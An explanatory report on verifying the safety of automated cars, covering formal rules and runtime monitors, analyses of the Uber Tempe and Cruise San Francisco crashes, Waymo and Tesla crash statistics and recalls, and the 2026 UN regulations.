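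The standard is meant to be technology-neutral, so a developer can use a model other than RSS. Its annexes give examples of how to apply the assumptions. According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

Developers also need suitable values. A companion review collects measurements of how road users move, and a later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to identify and validate values or ranges. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, keeps both exclusions. The working group has completed the amendment, but its page lists it as awaiting publication.

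### Checking the rules by machine

A proof on paper can depend on an unstated condition, such as the requirement that the front car brakes harder. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, therefore wrote the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with both continuous motion and discrete decisions. They proved that these rules prevent collisions and are optimal. They then narrowed the permitted choices to one definite controller and translated it into Python in a way that preserves the proof. In simulation, monitors derived from the model check whether the cars still behave as the model assumes. If a simulated run is a counterexample to an unverified version of the rules, the researchers can trace it back to the model.

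Other papers have extended the RSS rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents a framework for proving safety at intersections. In its experiments, the resulting condition was safe and not overly cautious. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) builds a model in small, separately proven steps to handle variations of a scenario.

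*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the RSS condition as the switching rule in a Simplex architecture, with the required response as the fallback. The main controller takes over again only when the condition holds with some margin. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the rules are more a way to break safety into conditions a computer can check than a method of driving.

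### Can a proof rely on other drivers?

Pek and Althoff object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees, because other people may not follow the common-sense rules it assumes. They also object that it lacks a formal specification against which a car could check its planned movements. The machine-checked versions of RSS answer much of the second objection, at least for the situations they cover.

The first objection is harder to answer. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* concedes that the assumption that all vehicles comply may be false, which could make a proof less valuable. It argues that the rules are reasonable enough for vehicles to follow and that a safety architecture can enforce them. But such an architecture can only control automated vehicles, so a person driving an older car can still tailgate or run a red light.

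A planner needs some assumption about how other road users will move. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, notes that a planner that allowed for every physically possible movement could not even pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because that car could always swerve across. A planner that considered only the most likely movements would be unprepared for unusual ones. He proposes planning for everything that traffic law allows, including emergency braking and sudden lane changes, but not for a car doing 120 km/h in a town.

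### Computing every lawful movement

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents a safety layer that makes this calculation while the car drives. Its goal, which the paper calls legal safety, is that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic law.

Pek and Althoff describe such a layer. An ordinary planner first proposes a comfortable movement based on what others will probably do. The layer then computes, for each moment of the next few seconds, all the space that other road users could lawfully occupy. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still avoid that space, and adds a fallback from there, in which the car brakes or swerves and ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.

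Suppose a car drives at 10 metres a second, needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 9.3 metres to stop. If a pedestrian could lawfully be on the road 25 metres ahead, the car can continue for 15.7 metres, or almost 1.6 seconds, before it must begin the fallback. At 20 planning cycles a second, the planner has about 31 chances to find a new path that the layer can verify. If none succeeds, the car carries out the fallback it already has. The safety proof is again step by step, because the car starts at a standstill and only replaces one verified plan with another.

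At high speed, swerving often needs less room than braking. With the same braking, a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds needs 62 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. If it can accelerate sideways at 6 metres per second squared, it can move 3.5 metres sideways into a free lane within about 38 metres.

Pek and colleagues tested their layer on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car made only safe movements, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. According to Tech Briefs, these tests were simulations built from data collected on drives through Munich. Pek's *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020) adds more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7 Series, including some with simulated vehicles and pedestrians in its path. In recorded traffic, the method did not make the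 car overly cautious, and a user study of adaptive cruise control suggested that passengers felt safer and more comfortable with the layer.

These results mainly show that the calculation is fast enough and that the software does what the proof requires, since by design the car follows only verified plans. In a replay, the recorded road users also cannot react to the car. Scimex's *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm* notes that BMW was among the funders.

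Legal safety still relies on other people's behaviour, but the assumptions come from traffic law instead of common sense. When the car observes someone breaking a rule, it can adapt its prediction, for example by allowing for higher speeds from a speeding driver. But the change may come too late if the first sign of a violation is a car running a red light a few metres away. Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. Koschi's method adds imaginary road users in areas the car cannot see, but these also obey traffic law.

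### Safe now, stuck later

A car that never moves obeys every RSS rule. Commands can also be safe at each moment but make it impossible to finish the journey, just as a barrier filter can leave a robot stuck in front of a pillar. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor for such cases. Before the car carries out a high-level command, such as a change of lane and speed, the monitor simulates several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would get too close to others or to the edge of the road, or if it would miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of its travel budget. After a rejection, the car follows its lane and slows down.

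In a driving simulator, Tsai and Hariri inserted faulty commands and ran each method 108 times. The car completed 44% of its missions without a monitor. It also completed 44% with a Simplex safety layer that checked only the driving and detected none of the mission faults. With the new monitor, the car completed 73% of its missions and entered a restricted area in 15% of runs, down from 31%.

Looking ahead one step gave a success rate of 52%, while four steps gave 72%. At four steps, the monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands in runs without faults. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, the monitor raised the success rate of a learned driving controller from 28% to 75%.

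Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed runs that used the monitor. In all of them the fallback took over but the mission still failed, and in 24 the car also failed to meet basic driving safety, for example by coming too close to another vehicle. Most of the failures happened in dense traffic, where slowing down in the lane left the car few ways to recover.

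## Two automated-car crashes in which the fallback failed: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In Tempe, Arizona, the fallback for an automated test car was a human operator, who was looking away when the car killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco, an automated car's fallback was to pull over to the side of the road, and it dragged an injured woman six metres while doing so.

### Tempe: a pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

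At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted to test automated driving hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software classified each object it detected and predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after tracking that person consistently as a pedestrian, which it never did here:

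| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | vehicle or unknown, alternating | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | bicycle | stationary |
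| 2.5 | 72 km/h | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | bicycle | in the car's path |

The car's radar first detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

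### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms, the same concern that led the designers of Auto GCAS to delay its recoveries. But Uber's software did not warn the operator when this one-second delay began.

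Once the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. A few months earlier,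 Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the video from the camera facing the operator.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's conversion switched it off whenever the automated driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test centre's track experiment with a dummy, a standard XC90 also avoided the crash or slowed down considerably.

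### Analysis: when the car could still have stopped

These calculations use the NTSB's data but are not its findings. When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even without the one-second delay, it would have hit the woman at more than 50 km/h, because the brakes, applied at the permitted rate, needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. To stop in time within those limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, so it had left its recoverable set a full second before the software registered an emergency.

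Three of the five assumptions behind a per-step guarantee failed in the Tempe crash. The model of other people's movement did not account for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The state estimate included her position but repeatedly lost track of her movement. The fallback relied on an operator who was not watching the road. Uber had also limited the actuators, in this case the brakes, to less force than the car could deliver.

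A barrier filter that used the software's predictions would not have intervened in time, since none of them put the pedestrian in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. Whether a distance rule would have worked depends on the speed the software estimated for her. If she walked at 1.5 metres a second and the car hit her 1.2 metres in from its left side, the values that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives for pedestrians imply that she could have moved another 2.6 metres sideways before stopping. The rule would then have triggered about 2.5 seconds before impact, just early enough for the car to stop. If the software had treated her as stationary, the rule would have reserved only 50 centimetres for her and triggered about 1.1 seconds before impact, too late to stop.

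The software repeatedly predicted that the object would stay still or travel along the next lane, but the object kept moving towards the car's lane. A monitor that compared each prediction with the next measurement could have ordered the car to slow down after the first few mismatches, even if the software had not identified the object. A second monitor that tracked the operator's gaze could have raised an alarm long before the woman appeared.

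### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph (40 km/h) and put two people in each. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and let the braking build up four times as fast. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. With the faster build-up, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before the Tempe impact would have hit the woman at roughly 36 km/h.

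Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but engineers who know the details of a crash can easily design software that avoids it.

The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated cars on public roads, and that Arizona require these companies to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks.

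### San Francisco: the first impacts

The most detailed account of the San Francisco crash comes from Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary whose car was involved. Cruise (2024) is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that the company filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. It includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, based on Cruise's data. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the public version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024) examined the crash independently, but used the Quinn Emanuel report and the Exponent analysis as sources.

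At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the lane of a driverless Cruise car and paused in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 km/h without braking. The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

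The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits the woman; the Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m from the point of contact |
| −0.25 s | Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
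| 1.83 s | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts because her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | Software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | Cruise car comes to its final stop, about 6 m further on |

Exponent concluded that a human driver, who typically takes two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, would probably not have avoided the first contact with the woman. It also concluded that the Cruise car might not have avoided the contact even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. The published measurements do not clearly support this second conclusion. Exponent calculated that the car could avoid her if it requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car still had 2.9 seconds and about 23 metres, more than three times the distance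 it needed to stop. The redacted pages may explain the discrepancy. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, but its planner did not account for a possible collision between them.

### The prescribed fallback, on a false picture

The car's software detected the collision but misidentified which side of the car had been hit, because it relied on the tracked position of the object just before impact. The woman was lying on the road, and the laser sensors used for this purpose detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact.

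Cruise's design called for the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind and stay there. Because the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, the car instead carried out an "outermost lane stop", which was meant to take it out of traffic to a minimal risk condition, or safe state. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a place to stop further on. The car accelerated to 12 km/h while dragging the pedestrian.

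Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car carried out the fallback its designers had prescribed for a side impact. A fault check triggered the immediate stop because the pedestrian's body had made the left rear wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The left wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked her after the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

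### Analysis: which checks could have kept the car still

The state estimate failed first, wrongly placing the woman beside the car and misplacing the edge of the lane. The fallback then failed because its safety depended on that estimate. The motion model allowed for people walking or running, but not for someone thrown by another car. The stated safety property was also incomplete if it required the car to leave traffic but did not require that nobody be underneath. The brakes and motors worked as commanded.

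A distance rule would have done little about the first impact, because no reasonable limit on a pedestrian's acceleration covers a person thrown off a car's roof. A simpler rule, to brake whenever a collision happens nearby, might have worked. A barrier filter would not have prevented the dragging, because it would have calculated its margin from the positions of tracked people, and the software was not tracking anyone under the car.

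A runtime monitor could have enforced a rule that needed less information, such as "after hitting a person, never move until someone confirms that the way is clear". Because this is a "never" rule, a monitor can enforce it by blocking the drive command. The rule depends only on whether a collision happened, which the software detected correctly. The software got the location of the collision wrong, but the rule doesn't use it. Cruise's software already treated anything other than a large object or motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian when choosing its response, so the rule would have applied even if the software was unsure what the car had hit.

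A car that stays put when it could have moved safely blocks a lane, while one that moves when it should have stayed put may crush someone. This difference in harm favours standing still when the software cannot reliably tell a frontal impact from a side impact.

### The recall and the loss of the permit

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It accused the company of failing to disclose, at a meeting the day after the crash, that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders knew this before the meeting but planned to let a video "speak for itself", and that connection problems may have kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. The firm found no proof of intentional deception, though it worked for Cruise and did not interview the regulators.

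On 7 November, Cruise filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). As NHTSA quotes the recall, the defect could make a car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision. The remedy was a software update. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to *Cruise Llc*, a copy of the recall entry. Cruise updated its supervised test cars remotely and had to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

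Cruise also halted all its driving operations in the United States, and listed the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the agencies looking into the crash. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Later in 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

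### Checking a fallback before it moves

Verified designs usually check a fallback against the state estimate when they switch to it. That is enough for a car that brakes to a standstill on a clear road. But the estimate is least reliable after a collision, which may have damaged sensors or put a person where no sensor can detect them.

A fallback that moves the car therefore needs its own check before it starts. If the car is already standing still after a collision, it should move only if there is positive evidence that the space under and around it is empty, for example from sensors that cover the underside or from a remote operator. "No person detected" is too weak a condition, since it was met in San Francisco. Cruise's car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, which left no time for a person to check. Notes from Cruise's internal review, which Quinn Emanuel could not verify,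 record that one remote worker saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

The check also has to continue during the manoeuvre. Traction control reacted two seconds before the wheel-speed mismatch triggered the stop. If the software had treated unexpected resistance after a collision as a sign that a person might be under the car, it could have ended the dragging earlier.

Cruise's recall addressed the decision to pull over, and Uber restored braking that its earlier design had withheld. Current rules for automated cars, such as the 2026 UN regulation, also set requirements for fallbacks. Staying stopped can also be dangerous, because the car may be resting on the injured person or blocking an ambulance. A car that stops after hitting someone therefore needs a way to call for help and a procedure for rescuers to move or lift it safely.

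## Evidence from miles driven: Waymo's crash record and its school-bus recall

The main alternative to proving that a car is safe is to let it drive and count its crashes. Unlike a proof, a crash count includes failures that no one foresaw. But counting takes a great many miles, especially for deaths, which are rare. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the longest record of this kind.

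### The rule of three

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile and every mile carries the same risk, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). When r is 3/n, that chance is about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. After n miles without a death, the rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. To show that its cars are no deadlier than the 2025 rate, a company would need about 273 million miles without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles, and two deaths to about 572 million. The required distance also grows as human drivers improve. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that NHTSA's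 rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, which raises the death-free distance to 294 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this kind of calculation in 2016 to argue that test driving alone could not show that automated cars were safe before release. Showing that a car is five times safer than average takes about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

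By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to the safety page that Waymo maintains. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
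| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals follow from those counts and reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the human benchmark.

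The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. A car that obeys the signals can avoid many intersection crashes, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

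*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier rounds of this comparison, which Waymo's researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than human drivers' and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in intersection crashes. The current figures use the same methods but have not been reviewed by a journal.

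### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. The rule of three does not apply to its cars because they have been in fatal crashes. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an article defending Waymo, counts two in about 220 million miles. Neither person who died was riding in the Waymo car.

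Two fatal crashes in that distance are consistent with a true rate of about 0.1 to 3.3 per 100 million miles. The national death rate of 1.10 is well inside this range, although it counts deaths instead of crashes and also covers freeways and country roads. City Journal counts three Waymo crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Since two of the three were fatal, deaths may not have fallen by the same 95% as the combined category.

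Waymo also cites its own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on how realistically the other vehicles move in the simulations.

### Easier roads, weaker drivers, company data

Critics object that Waymo's cars have had easier driving because they drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-recorded crashes (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The comparisons leave out freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so this does not distort them, but the results apply only to surface streets. They also don't cover driving in snow, since the cities in the comparison get almost none.

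Waymo's cars often drive empty, which could lower their injury-crash rate because there is nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that deployed airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes.

The average human driver may also be too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can partly answer the complaint that its cars do better because they are newer. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than all human drivers.

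Open Plans, a New York advocacy group, and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers. According to City Journal, they found 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo nationally and 2.15 for New York's for-hire fleet. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, however, Waymo's rate was about 50% higher, and the report called the difference significant. But the 95% intervals, 0.003 to 0.040 per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet, overlap so much that the data don't show which rate is higher.

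The remaining objection is that the data come from Waymo. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and anyone can download the list, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, checked the crashes independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 federal reports from all companies to 736 real crashes on public roads. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

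By this test, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 59% to 75%. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), city rates ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

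Teoh and colleagues still had to use Waymo's mileage, and their preprint had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains about how much sorting the data required, and Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. But they have no stake in Waymo's success and reached a similar conclusion using a different method, so Waymo's choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

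### Tesla's zero

Tesla published its first safety report on driverless taxis online in October 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), it covers 3,112,541 miles in six cities between 22 January and 18 October, with no injuries, no deployed airbags and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. The headline of the Russian article *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026) claims there was not a single crash, which is more than these figures show.

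The cars had no injury crashes in 3.11 million miles, which by the rule of three puts their rate below about 0.96 per million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, or about 2.9 per million miles. If that estimate is right, the cars' injury-crash rate is at most a third of the human rate.

The other zero counts are weaker evidence. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have hit slightly more than 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists on average over this distance, so most groups of human drivers would also have hit none. The upper bound on the death rate is 96 per 100 million miles, almost 90 times the national rate. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain, too few to rule out an injury rate in rain nine times that of human drivers.

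On 2 December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is not clear whether these include miles with a human supervisor. NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools. Nobody was hurt in those cases, so they do not change the zero counts.

### Passing the school bus

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Austin's school district then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo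 recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving in the city while children travel to and from school. By 5 December, the count was 20 cases in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the recall documents, which trace the violations to Waymo's designing its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including school buses. A car yielding to a bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

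The cars' software had therefore determined that they should yield, but a second goal overrode the first. As with the Cruise car in San Francisco, a runtime monitor could have kept these cars still, here until the bus's red lights stopped flashing. If the lights stuck on, the monitor could hold a car in place indefinitely, so a remote worker would also need to be able to release it.

Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and announced the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 5 December. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. Citations alone cannot test his claim, because it depends on how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Officials in Austin recorded at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall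 On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If that period contains about 20 school weeks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of Austin's 1.5 a week in autumn 2025. But citation counts leave out violations that nobody saw or filmed.

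### How a good average hides a broken rule

Waymo reported no injuries from these incidents, so they added nothing to its crash statistics. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, the 26 passes in Austin and Atlanta would have had a 97% chance of harming nobody, in which case the crash record would have looked the same whether or not Waymo repaired the fault. Even a child's death would have raised pedestrian injury crashes only from 7 to 8, against 93 expected, which is still a reduction of more than 91%. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) similarly notes that a study of collisions leaves out passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles.

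In a separate incident in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Reuters mentioned NHTSA's inquiry in November without reporting a result.

Problems with Waymo's freeway service also recurred after a recall. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, recalled almost 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

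California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would have excluded them anyway because it covers only surface streets.

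### New software, old miles

Waymo pools the crash records of all its software releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. It assesses every new release separately before use. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure what the company's cars have done so far, but the pooled record is weaker evidence about the next release, which may contain a fault that none of the earlier ones had.

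The school-bus recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. This suggests that an update introduced the fault after Waymo had passed 100 million miles. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at 2 million a week at the time, so the fleet drove roughly 22 million miles on these releases in 11 weeks. Even if no one had died over that distance, we could conclude only that the death rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles, which is about 12 times the national rate.

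Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, a software release would still need 16 months without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the national average. Most code carries over from one release to the next, so miles driven on earlier releases remain partly relevant, but crash counts cannot show how relevant they are.

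### When the lesson is a death

Engineers can learn from a crash only after it has happened. If an update made a fleet three times as deadly as the average driver, the fleet would cause about four deaths over 124 million miles, which Waymo would drive in about seven months at its 2026 pace. Four is the fewest deaths over that distance from which engineers could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the fleet was worse than average.

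Developers can learn from rule violations with much less harm than from crashes, because violations are more frequent and usually hurt nobody. Austin's school district found the school-bus fault within weeks by recording its own buses, but each time a car drove past one, whether anyone was hurt depended on luck. The 2026 UN regulation requires monitoring after deployment, which can collect such cases systematically but can only find faults in cars that are already driving among people.

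## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the United Nations body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. Both require the manufacturer to write a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and to keep reporting on its vehicles once they are on the road, but neither sets a maximum failure rate.

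### Two rules with different legal force

WP.29 needed two versions because its members belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the approval. The 1998 Agreement also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The treaty's members agree on global technical regulations and then decide how to put them into national law. The drafters aimed for the same technical requirements in both versions.

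| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Status | in the treaty's registry since 24 June 2026 | open to objections for six months from 30 July 2026 |
| Effect | governments consider it for national law | authorities use it to approve vehicles |
| Who checks | depends on national law | the approval authority, before sale |

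Twelve parties voted for the global technical regulation, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. These votes are from *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects and summarises the forum's documents. Each party should now start its national process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Countries may also keep stricter rules.

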